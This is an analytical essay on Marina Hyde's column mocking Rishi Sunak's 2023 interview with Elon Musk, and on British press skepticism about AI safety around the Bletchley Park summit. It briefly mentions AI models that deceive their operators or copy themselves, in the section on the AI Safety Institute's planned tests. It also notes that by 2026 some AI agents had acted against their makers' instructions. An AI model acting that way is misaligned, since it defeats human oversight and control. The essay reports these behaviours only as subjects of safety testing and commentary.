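# Marina Hyde's columns and British press skepticism about AI safety

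## The 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Musk interview and Marina Hyde

Marina Hyde is an English journalist who wrote satirical columns for the Guardian, a left-leaning British daily, from 2000 until October 2026. On 3 November 2023 she published a column about Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, who had interviewed the technology billionaire Elon Musk on stage in London the previous evening. Sunak had just hosted the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War.

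AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The worst harm discussed that week was existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their future. The main question about a column like Hyde's is whether it makes fun of that danger or only of the people offering to deal with it. The answer depends on facts her readers already knew.

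### Why Sunak took up AI safety

Sunak came to the subject as an enthusiast who had an MBA from Stanford and had lived in California. When he opened London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, he focused on competition, saying that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). Safety was part of his pitch, and he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*. In June he agreed with President Biden that Britain would host an international summit, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

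Sunak gave his reasons on 26 October, the week before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said AI could make chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse easier. In the most extreme case, he said, humanity could lose control of a "super intelligence". He granted that this was very unlikely, that some experts think it will never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be grave and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk.

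Sunak was asking the public to take the risk seriously partly because the AI companies did, so anyone who distrusted the companies could distrust his argument too.

Sunak said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organizations building it, which were also competing to build the best models quickest, and that government should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he wanted to encourage innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His plan was for the state to learn to test the models. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute. Much of the rest of the speech was about supercomputers, visas, tax and the investment that a reputation for safe AI would attract.

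Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, saw other motives as well. On the day of the speech, he wrote that the summit might be Sunak's best chance of a legacy, with perhaps less than a year left in office, and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) also thought readers should take the prime minister at his word, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. That seems fair. A politician can believe in a danger and also enjoy being seen to deal with it, and that week's satire mostly mocked the enjoyment.

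### The summit and what came out of it

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The politicians included Kamala Harris, the US vice president, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The best-known people from the industry were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. It also includes the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, which campaign about extinction, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns about bias in systems already in use. The Chinese government attended too, after Sunak invited it despite domestic objections.

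On the first day, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories defined frontier AI as, roughly, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies to address them, support an international research network and keep meeting. They also wrote that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they set no limits on what a company may build and no penalties. Governments promised to act "as appropriate" and recognized that their approaches might differ.

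On the second day, several governments and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Countries also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Sunak told a press conference that the meeting would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

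Participants raised stronger measures but put them off. According to the UK government, several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. One proposal was to presume a model dangerous until its maker had shown otherwise, and another was to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants also disagreed about priorities, with some arguing that AI's effect on democracy, human rights and equality was itself the urgent threat. The chair recorded that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms did not exclude each other, which is logically true but does not settle how ministers should divide their time.

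Of everything announced that week, the AI Safety Institute was the most solid, since it had staff, computers and a budget. The government made it out of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce and kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. Its job was to test advanced models, do safety research and share information. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four early subjects for tests:

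- capabilities that would help someone do deliberate harm, such as designing a weapon
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- signs that a model might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself

The government said the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and companies would share information voluntarily. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the company and the government, but they could not stop a launch themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's policy side all welcomed the new body in the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A supporter could see those endorsements as a diplomatic success, though a cynic could wonder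 what the companies had been asked to give up. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Meta's endorsement in that press release came from its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, who had been Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. His career gave commentators a basis for the theory, and the jokes, that Sunak was looking for a job in California. Gill mentioned the theory without endorsing it and cited Hyde's column in a footnote.

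### The Musk interview

Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owned the social network X, and had warned about AI for around a decade. He had also helped found OpenAI, and his newer AI company, xAI, was on the summit's guest list. Sunak's public conversation with him took place on the evening of Thursday 2 November, after the summit had closed, at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. Some coverage gave the wrong location, including the picture caption on an opinion piece in the Independent, *When Rishi met Elon* (Moore, 2023), which placed it "at the Bletchley Park AI summit". The location matters when weighing the satire, because an embarrassing interview in London is poor evidence about what 28 governments had agreed at Bletchley Park, fifty miles away.

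LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023) put the length of Sunak's event with Musk at 50 minutes. The Guardian's *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* (2023) put it at 40, with Sunak asking Musk questions for 25 of them. Villegas's *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* (2023) reported that more than 300 business leaders attended.

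Journalists also reported on how the event was run. An eyewitness for the New Statesman, a left-leaning weekly, wrote that journalists sat in the back rows on one side of the room and could not ask questions. The BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed* reported that guests from the technology industry could. Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage. Nobody broadcast the event live, and Musk's platform, X, had exclusive rights to show it, so other channels had to take their pictures from there.

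Sunak took off his jacket, said he was "very excited" to have Musk there, and told him that Bill Gates thought nobody of their time had done more to push the bounds of science and innovation. The American magazine Skeptic later published a lightly edited transcript, in which Sunak's questions read as less silly than their reputation. He asked why people should worry about AI, what governments should do about it, whether they could hire experts fast enough, whether China could be trusted, and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use. But he asked Musk to judge government policy so often that it grates. He explained that he had invited China despite criticism and asked for Musk's thoughts, and Musk called the decision "essential". Still, when Musk suggested that governments could do a lot of good just by understanding AI and alerting the public, without any power of enforcement,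 Sunak answered that he hoped they could do better than that.

Nearly every report picked up three of Musk's remarks. He predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", because AI would be able to do everything, and that people would live on a "universal high income" but might struggle to find meaning in life. He said regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing", as in sport. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) led with that remark. He also observed that a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere", including up the stairs, asked what would happen if a software update made it unfriendly, and said he wanted an off-switch. Sunak replied that everyone had seen films like that. Reports treated the exchange as comedy, and it was funny, but participants at Bletchley had just seriously discussed off-switches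 for critical infrastructure.

Accounts differ on how far Sunak stood up to Musk. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, found the conversation "oddly deferential" and complained that Musk's claims about work and AI friends went unchallenged. In the transcript, Sunak calls universal high income "a nice phrase" and describes Musk's future as a largely positive place to steer toward. But Villegas reported that Sunak disagreed with Musk about work, so "unchallenged" is a slight overstatement. The deference lay more in the manner and staging of the interview, and in the fact that a head of government was asking the questions. Sunak also said he wanted to bring Silicon Valley's culture to Britain, with more people willing to give up a regular wage and "be comfortable with failure". Critics called him out of touch for this the next morning.

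### Marina Hyde

Hyde started out at the Sun, a tabloid, as a temporary secretary on the show-business desk, and joined the Guardian in 2000, at first to write its diary column. She later wrote about politics, celebrity and sport, often treating politics as a form of celebrity. She won Political Commentator of the Year at the National Press Awards in 2019, Columnist of the Year at the British Journalism Awards in 2019 and 2020, and Sports Journalist of the Year at the British Sports Journalism Awards in 2020, the first woman to win it. *What Just Happened?!* (2022) collects her columns from 2016 to 2022, the years of Brexit and the pandemic.

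Hyde also works in entertainment. She wrote for *Avenue 5*, an HBO comedy set on a spaceship, and worked on *The Franchise*, an HBO satire about making superhero films. In November 2023, the month of the summit, she and the novelist and television presenter Richard Osman began a podcast, *The Rest Is Entertainment*. Her final Guardian column appeared on 2 October 2026, after 25 years by The Irish Times's count (*Marina Hyde’s last Guardian column*, 2026). Ten days later Goalhanger (2026), the podcast company associated with the former footballer Gary Lineker, announced Always On, a media venture built around her. Tobitt (2026) described it in *Marina Hyde launches 'Always On' personal media brand backed by Goalhanger* as her own platform and the company's first product of its kind.

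### Columns, framing and skepticism

British newspapers label news and comment separately. A news reporter sets out what happened and who said what, and attributes opinions to other people. A columnist gives her own judgment, assumes the reader has seen the news, and need not have attended the event. The parliamentary sketch, a form peculiar to the British press, is written by someone who watches the day's business from the gallery and reviews it much as a critic reviews a play. A sketch-writer has to describe the scene in detail, while a columnist can leave it after a paragraph to pursue an argument. Hyde was a columnist, though she borrowed freely from the sketch.

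Comic exaggeration in this kind of writing is not a factual claim, as a court found in a case about Hyde's work. Elton John sued the Guardian for libel over a spoof diary she wrote in his name in 2008. He lost when the judge held that its irony and teasing did not amount to defamation.

On the morning after the interview, The Independent's political correspondent filed a news story headlined "Sunak clashes with Elon Musk" (Forrest, 2023), which centred on the disagreement about work. Eight hours later the paper ran *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe* (O'Grady, 2023), a comment piece written much like a sketch. A reader of the first could conclude that the prime minister had argued back, and a reader of the second that he was a fan. This is framing, or selecting some aspects of an event so that readers see it as one kind of problem and not another.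 Framing doesn't require falsehood, and news reporters do it too. The Guardian's news report cast Sunak as an "eager chatshow host" on the day that Hyde's column came out.

Writers who sneered at the summit expressed different kinds of skepticism, illustrated here with invented quotations. Skepticism about the danger is doubt that advanced AI threatens humanity: "The computers will wipe us out, apparently, just as soon as one of them can work the printer." Skepticism about the messenger is doubt about the motives or fitness of those who warn of AI or offer to control it: "The man who says AI may kill us all would like you to know that his own version is available by subscription." Skepticism about the policy is doubt that a government's response is serious or aimed at the right harms: "Faced with a threat to the entire species, ministers have acted decisively and booked a country house."

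A person can hold any one of these views without the others, though a joke easily blends them. The last two even fit well with fear of AI, since someone who expects a catastrophe has the most reason to care who is in charge of preventing it. Musk is an example. Hours before his interview with Sunak, he posted a cartoon on X that, according to BreakingNews.ie (2023), appeared to suggest that leaders at the summit cared less about safety than about developing the technology first.

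## How Hyde's writing on AI makes its case

Hyde's column appeared the day after the interview, under a headline that, as Gill cites it, called the prime minister "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope". The same day, a commenter on MetaFilter, an American discussion site, copied two paragraphs of it into a thread called *One of these people is telling the truth* (2023). The analysis below covers only those two paragraphs, so something missing from them may well appear elsewhere in the column. The rest of the column probably includes the theory that Sunak wanted a job in California, since Gill cites the column for it.

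The two paragraphs make one argument about Sunak's character. Hyde says that he is a fan of technology companies, so he doesn't mind them taking power from people like himself, and that this is why he laughs when one of their owners tells him something alarming. Each step comes with a joke, and some of the jokes have much more evidence behind them than others.

### Blair's weakness and Sunak's

Hyde begins with Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, who in her view was "pathetically impressed by rich people". She sees a similar fault in Sunak, which she calls "starry-eyed tech fandom". She means that Sunak is less critical of people who own technology companies, and that this is a personal weakness rather than a considered policy.

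Hyde argues by analogy, comparing Sunak with Blair. She gives no example of Blair's weakness because her readers could supply their own, such as his stay at the Sardinian villa of Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian media billionaire and prime minister. Once they have agreed about Blair, they are more likely to agree about Sunak. Choosing a Labour leader also protects her from the charge that a left-leaning paper is just being rude about a Conservative.

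Hyde alludes to the Blair years again a little later, when she writes that Sunak has always seemed "intensely relaxed" about national leaders losing power. Peter Mandelson, one of Blair's closest allies, said in 1998 that New Labour was "intensely relaxed about people getting filthy rich" as long as they paid their taxes. Hyde doesn't explain the allusion, but a reader who catches it sees Sunak extending New Labour's ease about private fortunes to private government.

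Hyde's comparison of Sunak with Blair, who on her account would fall for "almost any rich person", leaves out the possibility that Sunak's interest in technology was also a qualification. She writes that he seems "most in his element" in situations like the Musk interview. Gill used nearly the same words a few days later, writing that Sunak is "in his element" when he talks about technology, innovation and enterprise finance. Gill meant that Sunak knows the subject, though he added that it is hard to enthuse about it without seeming out of touch. Hyde treats the same ease as a sign that he is too easily impressed, but a prime minister can be both knowledgeable and too easily impressed.

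### Butlers and overlords

Hyde's central claim is that Sunak, since long before he became prime minister, has seemed to encourage a future in which technology firms run the world, even though it would reduce the power of his own office. In that future, national leaders take a "front-of-house role". They shake hands and look like leaders, but they are really "butlers to the true supranational overlords".

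This caricature greatly exaggerates a real tendency, but the choice of a butler is exact. A butler is dignified, well dressed and in charge of the other staff, yet he doesn't decide anything that matters. Hyde uses the joke to make a serious claim that governments are keeping the ceremony of power while companies acquire the power itself.

Hyde's only evidence here is a slogan, "Companies over countries", which she attributes to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It shows something of one founder's ambitions, but it doesn't show anything about Sunak. She words her claims about Sunak carefully, writing that he "has seemed" to encourage this future, "has always seemed" relaxed about it and "seems" at home with Musk. A columnist is entitled to report impressions, but a reader who remembers the butlers and not the hedged wording will think she made a much firmer claim than she did.

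Hyde had better evidence available, since Downing Street had let Musk's platform control the pictures and Sunak had asked Musk to approve of a diplomatic decision. Gill, who thought the summit a success, made a point close to Hyde's without trying to be funny. He wrote that the spectacle might seem "to devalue the office of PM" and that it was fair to ask whether Downing Street had needed to yield so much to Musk to get the interview. He also thought that technology and commerce drive the development of AI while governments try to catch up. He found it telling that anyone could regard a job in Silicon Valley as a suitable next step for a former British prime minister.

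The strongest support for the butler joke is the policy that the two paragraphs don't mention. The new AI Safety Institute would test models that companies chose to share, and it could not stop a launch. A critic could fairly say that the state was deferring to the companies.

But the same policy is also the best evidence against her. Sunak had set up the institute so that AI companies would not be the only ones judging the safety of their own work, and he had told Musk on stage that he hoped governments could do more than raise the alarm. That does not sound like a man who actively wants companies to rule. The Bletchley Declaration is also awkward for her argument, because China's government signed it and few people think Xi Jinping takes orders from Alibaba.

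Gill, writing the week after the summit, judged that a fortnight earlier its results "would have looked like the upper end of plausible outcomes". Hyde was reviewing an interview and did not have to list those results, but a reader who learned about the summit only from her paragraphs would not know that it had produced any.

Hyde's target is the man interviewing Musk, and she criticizes Musk himself only lightly. Seal reported that Musk used the interview to renew his call for regulation. A writer who wanted to discredit him could have asked whether he hoped the rules would slow down his AI company's competitors. In these paragraphs Hyde implies that he is one of the overlords, but she doesn't question his sincerity about AI.

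### The giggle

Hyde's next sentence is the most relevant to AI safety. She writes that watching Sunak "giggle along" to Musk's "wry but clear warnings about humanoid robots" reminded her that he is "an odd man, who doesn't really get a lot of things".

Without the comedy, Hyde's argument is that Musk described a danger in terms anyone could have understood, and Sunak responded in the wrong way. Her evidence is what she saw, and other accounts support it. Newsio's *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023) mentions the giggling in its headline and describes a "softball event" with no difficult questions.

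"Wry but clear" is also a fair description of Musk. A MetaFilter commenter quoted him as saying there was "a safety concern, especially with humanoid robots", because a car at least can't chase you into a building or up a tree. He phrased this as a joke but plainly meant it. A similar mismatch appears in the exchange about jobs in the London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins*. Sunak tried to steer Musk toward the reassuring answer that AI creates new work and politicians help by improving education. Musk replied that AI was the most disruptive force in history and that nobody would need to work, and added that he didn't know whether this made people comfortable.

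The giggle is much weaker evidence about Sunak. Musk was inviting laughter, and the prime minister was not the only one who laughed. Mediaite's *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit* reports that people around the room laughed when Musk suggested AI friends might surpass human ones, and that the two men then joked together about a fail-safe for rogue AI. Hosts ordinarily laugh at a guest's jokes out of politeness. Sunak also had a political reason to look relaxed, having told the public a week earlier not to lose sleep over the risk. His attempt to get a soothing answer about jobs suggests that he knew how alarming the subject was and was trying to manage it.

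Hyde explains the giggle by saying that such occasions represent "a future which doesn't trouble him, let alone frighten him". This is the weakest inference in the two paragraphs. Sunak may not have been frightened enough, but he had raised the loss of human control over AI in his Royal Society speech, which few heads of government had done in public by then.

### The kettle shop and Skynet

Hyde then turns from humanoid robots to what she considers Sunak's definitive post on "Musk's platform". During the pandemic, he wrote that he couldn't wait to get back to the pub, "and I don't even drink". She says the accompanying picture showed him giving a thumbs-up in the window of a luxury kettle shop.

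This device is called bathos, a sudden fall from a grand subject to a trivial one. Hyde's underlying claim is that Sunak performs enthusiasms he doesn't have and can't tell how the performance looks to other people. His post is better evidence for this than it first appears, because it is a specific public statement in his own words, which is more than she offers for the butlers. But it shows, at most, that he was awkward at seeming ordinary, and it isn't evidence about AI. Hyde uses it to make a general oddness plausible, then relies on that oddness to explain his reaction to Musk. The phrase "Musk's platform" is a small joke of its own, since Sunak posted the message before Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

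The last joke is about the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Hyde writes that after Thursday's encounter she "slightly got the impression" that Sunak could have watched the films "rooting for Skynet".

Hyde doesn't expect readers to believe this. Her serious point is that Sunak sympathizes with technology so automatically that he might not notice when it threatened him. But according to Newsio, Sunak and Musk agreed that, given what they had seen in the *Terminator* films, an off-switch for robots that go wrong was a good idea. So the films had already come up that evening, and Sunak had sided with the humans. Hyde's hedges ("slightly", "could have") keep the joke from being seriously unfair, but it depends on ignoring his answer.

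Hyde uses Skynet to suggest that Sunak isn't worried enough, but the film reference could also make AI risk easier to dismiss. Officials at Bletchley were worrying about models that might deceive their operators or copy themselves, and Skynet replaces these with a picture everyone knows to be fiction. The MetaFilter commenter who quoted Musk's line about robots added that people who cite science fiction when they discuss AI don't know what they are talking about. A reader who agrees could take Hyde's reference as a reason not to worry at all, a reaction Musk had already invited.

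### Whether this is skepticism about AI safety

In the two paragraphs, Hyde is skeptical of Sunak as the messenger. She doubts that he is fit to control a powerful industry he admires so much. Some skepticism about the policy follows, because a government of butlers to the industry could hardly regulate it, but she doesn't name any policy or suggest a better one.

Hyde expresses no skepticism about the danger. She calls Musk's warnings clear and Sunak, who giggled at them, odd. The joke only works if the warnings deserve some respect. If she had thought they were nonsense, Sunak's giggle would have been sensible and Musk would have been the obvious person to laugh at. The Skynet line likewise depends on the reader preferring humanity to the machines.

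This is easy to overinterpret. A clear warning can still be wrong, and Musk's was about robots on the stairs, not human extinction. The "future" that fails to frighten Sunak also seems to be the one Hyde has just described, in which companies rule and politicians serve them. Someone who thought existential risk from AI was a fantasy could share this fear about political power. Hyde could have written these paragraphs whether she believed AI would never threaten anyone's life or was deeply worried that it might.

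Hyde did not dismiss the risk of AI, so "skeptical of AI safety" is a poor label for her in that sense. It fits somewhat better if it means she distrusted the prime minister who had made AI safety his cause, but even then she complained that he took the warnings too lightly. Many people who work on AI safety say the same about politicians.

Readers didn't necessarily take away anything so precise. One MetaFilter commenter responded to the line about Sunak being an odd man with a long tirade about his stupidity. Another was unsure whether to worry more about Sunak fawning over Musk or about Musk's plans for everyone AI puts out of work. These are only two people on an American website, but they show how the same passage can add to one reader's contempt for a politician and another's worry about AI.

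### Hyde on AI after 2023

Hyde returned to AI on *The Rest Is Entertainment*, her podcast with Richard Osman, usually because it had disrupted some part of the entertainment business. In February 2024, after OpenAI showed a new video generator, they discussed what was coming and how soon in *Has AI come for Hollywood?* (2024). They interviewed the documentary maker Adam Curtis in *Adam Curtis on AI, the BBC and Bucks Fizz* (2025). That August, they took a question about an advertising campaign that had replaced a real woman with an AI-generated model in *Was Vogue Wrong to Publish a Fake Model?* (2025). In July 2026, they answered one about AI writing in magazines in *Take A Break's AI Fake Mistake* (2026).

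Another episode, *The Wild West of Noughties Reality TV*, covered OpenAI's closure of Sora 2, a video generator that was supposed to put film studios out of business. In their description, the producers ask whether Hollywood can relax or is simply "irrelevant to the tech titans of Silicon Valley". This resembles the old joke about the butlers, with studio bosses in place of prime ministers.

These descriptions list the episodes' subjects but don't record Hyde's opinions, and none of them mentions existential risk, Sam Altman, Musk's chatbot Grok or the AI policy of Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor. An entertainment podcast would be expected to discuss actors and magazines more than extinction, so its choice of subjects is weak evidence of her own priorities. The descriptions don't show whether she came to see AI as more or less dangerous after 2023. Her later Guardian columns, which this account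 does not cover, would be a better guide. Tobitt reported in October 2026 that a final collection of them, *What a Time to Be Alive!*, had just come out.

When Hyde launched Always On that month, Goalhanger's co-founder Jack Davenport said there was no one else who could "skewer the absurdity of a tech bro one minute" and get to the heart of a political story the next. He was promoting her, but his description fits her column about Sunak and Musk, although that column mostly mocks Sunak.

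## How other British commentators wrote about the summit

Other columnists, like Hyde, found Sunak's admiration for Musk funnier than anything agreed at Bletchley Park. Within days, writers in the Independent (a liberal online newspaper), the Spectator (a conservative weekly) and the New European (a weekly founded in opposition to Brexit) had all made some version of her joke. They agreed that Sunak had behaved like a fan, but they objected for quite different reasons.

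### Sunak the fan

Moore's imagined dialogue between Sunak and Musk came first. The Independent published it at 6.30 p.m. on 2 November, and he wrote it before he could have seen any of the real conversation. His Sunak keeps telling Musk that there is "no better leader" and ends by asking for work in California, where he already owns a penthouse, but Musk offers him Texas. The piece can't count as evidence about the interview, but it suggests that commentators were ready to portray Sunak as a fan and a job applicant before they saw it.

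The next morning, O'Grady portrayed Sunak, once head boy at Winchester, a private school, as a head boy who can't believe that the famous man he invited to address the sixth form came. Unlike Hyde, O'Grady is as rude about Musk as he is about Sunak. He calls Musk "nuts" and compares him to David Brent, the deluded manager in the BBC comedy *The Office*. He also turns the robots that can chase anyone anywhere into a "Starmerbot" that pursues Sunak through a string of lost by-elections. Hyde's readers might conclude that Sunak should have listened harder, but O'Grady gives little reason to think there was anything to listen to. He never argues that AI is safe, however.

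In *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in*, published in the Spectator, Lloyd Evans asked why a prime minister would invite a "foreign billionaire to pre-empt parliament" by shaping the country's rules. He also doubted the technology, recalling that experts in the 1970s promised the silicon chip would replace manual work by 2000, yet people still clean windows. Musk had said he would charge users of X a small fee because bots could now pass the tests meant to tell them from humans. Evans concluded that AI had failed one of its first challenges, but this example works against him, since on Musk's account the defenses were failing because the bots had become so good.

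His colleague Freddy Gray, in *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, mostly found the conversation dull. He thought Sunak sounded like the chief executive of a national shared office for start-ups, when most British people would rather be able to see a doctor. But Gray also noticed that Musk had raised the hard question of why anyone would bother to learn things if machines were more intelligent than any human. Sunak had asked about a TED talk on AI tutors, which didn't answer that question. This is a better criticism than complaining about the giggling, and Gray could only make it by taking Musk's premise seriously.

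The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* judged that the summit had gone well and called the summit's agreement "a genuinely respectable document", but complained that Sunak then let himself look like Musk's subordinate. The article also criticised him as tactless for urging people to give up a secure salary when his government had cut the benefits they would need if they failed. Another columnist in The New European could not imagine Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways, and concluded that Sunak had demeaned his office. The same writer pointed out that Joe Rogan, an American podcaster, had got much more out of Musk that week, including the claim that AI is "more dangerous than a nuclear bomb".

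Commentators on the left and right laughed at the same thing for different reasons. Hyde objected that companies were taking power from governments, and the New European's first columnist objected to a rich man recommending risk to people with no savings. Evans objected that the rich man was foreign and that Parliament had no part in the conversation. Gray was disappointed to see a manager instead of a leader. Any of these publications could have run the complaint about the dignity of the office.

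### Whether the summit achieved anything

Isabel Hardman wrote *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* for the Spectator straight after Sunak's closing press conference. Her doubts were about the policy. She noted that Sunak claimed to have secured state-backed testing of new models, but had to acknowledge that Britain would not lead the world on AI safety and regulation. The Australian edition ran the piece under a blunter headline, *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023).

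The warmest praise came from The Independent, which had also published Moore and O'Grady. In *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, its columnist granted that the "fanboy interview" was easy to mock but called the summit an unsung success, saying people had wrongly predicted that nobody would come and that those who did would agree nothing useful. The columnist defended both the interview and the invitation to China on the grounds that Musk and China were powers in the world, and a country that wanted to lead in technology had to deal with them whether it liked them or not. Gulf Today, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, carried a shorter version on 6 November, without the original's closing attack on Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition.

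The columnist admired the summit but was skeptical about the danger, doubting that killer robots would kill everyone. The columnist had not seen ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, do anything more useful than write good pastiches. But Musk had said the probability of AI going bad was "not zero per cent", and the columnist thought that was reason enough for governments to try to keep up. Sunak had argued much the same at the Royal Society. The columnist supported the policy but showed less sign than Hyde did of respecting the warnings behind it.

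The columnist attributed the sour coverage to voters having tired of the Conservatives, so that the government could now "do no right". That seems at least partly correct, because much of the satire would have worked equally well if Sunak had hosted a summit on another subject and then interviewed a celebrity from that field.

### The danger as a fantasy

In *Why are men so scared of robots?* (New Statesman, 3 November 2023), Pravina Rudra questioned the danger itself. She argued that Sunak and Musk wanted an enemy big enough to make heroes of them. Sunak collected lightsabers, Musk had appeared for ten seconds in *Iron Man 2*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped popularize the fear of superintelligence, had published a poem about an academic who becomes a caped superhero at night. She added that companies such as OpenAI might exaggerate the danger to justify keeping their models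 secret and to raise their value.

This may well describe some of the men involved, but explaining why people enjoy a belief doesn't show that it is false, just as a surgeon's enjoyment of feeling heroic doesn't show that the patient is well.

Rudra's argument about probability is better. She says effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, holds that even an improbable extinction outweighs every other concern because so many future lives are at stake. She compares this to the reasoning of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader and donor to the movement, whom a jury had just convicted of fraud. She suggests he gambled with his customers' money because the possible returns were so large. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes does lead to strange conclusions. But people disagreed about whether the probability was tiny, and the authorities she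 cites for calling the risk overhyped, Microsoft's president and Meta's chief AI scientist, worked for companies that were also building AI.

She also argued that even if the danger was real, the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to little beyond cooperation and research. That is a fair description of the declaration, but she doesn't mention the separate agreement on testing models before release.

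Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, doubted the danger on technical grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (November 2023), he wrote that ChatGPT predicted the next word so well that people imagined they were conversing with it, though it had "negligible understanding of the real world". He thought machines that could match humans at any intellectual task were still a long way off. Many informed people agreed with him then, but this part of his case has aged badly. By 2026, British columnists were arguing about what AI agents had done against their makers' instructions.

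| Writer | Outlet | Date | Main target | Kind of skepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde | Guardian | 3 November 2023 | Sunak as a fan of technology companies | Messenger |
| Moore | Independent | 2 November 2023 | Sunak as a job applicant | Messenger |
| O’Grady | Independent | 3 November 2023 | Sunak as a schoolboy, Musk as a crank | Messenger |
| Evans | Spectator | 3 November 2023 | Musk's influence on British rules | Messenger, and doubt about what AI can do |
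| Gray | Spectator | 3 November 2023 | Sunak as a manager | Messenger |
| The New European | New European | November 2023 | Sunak's political judgment | Messenger, with praise for the policy |
| The New European | New European | November 2023 | Damage to the office of prime minister | Messenger |
| Hardman | Spectator | 2–3 November 2023 | The summit's results | Policy |
| The Independent | Independent | By 6 November 2023 | The summit's critics | Danger, with praise for the policy |
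| Rudra | New Statesman | 3 November 2023 | Men who fear AI | Danger, messenger and policy |
| Malik | Observer | 26 November 2023 | Technology companies and their owners | Danger and messenger |

### The distraction argument

Malik's main argument, which doesn't depend on his view of the machines, was that a few people already hold power over the majority and that technology helps them keep it. He said it suits them to present AI's problems as technological and in the future, when the real problems are social and already here, such as biased software in courts, health care and recruitment. This is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already causes. Rudra made the same argument more briefly.

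*Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, March 2024) described what Malik called the "Egbert manoeuvre", which is to insist that a technology is so dangerous that only a select few may control it. The name comes from a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic war leads to a world government that an enlightened elite imposes on everyone else, and King Egbert remarks that the governed will show their consent by silence. Malik's example was OpenAI, which began as a charity for the benefit of humanity and later hid the workings of its models. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said this would keep them from people who might do harm. But in emails that OpenAI published during a legal dispute with Musk, Sutskever had told Musk years earlier that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk had agreed.

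Companies can use a danger as an excuse in this way, but it is also a reason to let outsiders examine their work. Sunak made that argument when he said the state should test models itself. If OpenAI is exploiting fear to avoid scrutiny, denying the danger removes its excuse but also weakens the case for forcing it to open up.

The argument also had support outside the opinion pages. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, reports that the editors of the journal Nature urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

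*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of existential risk produces hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the fear. It also argues that even if the talk did increase investment, this wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

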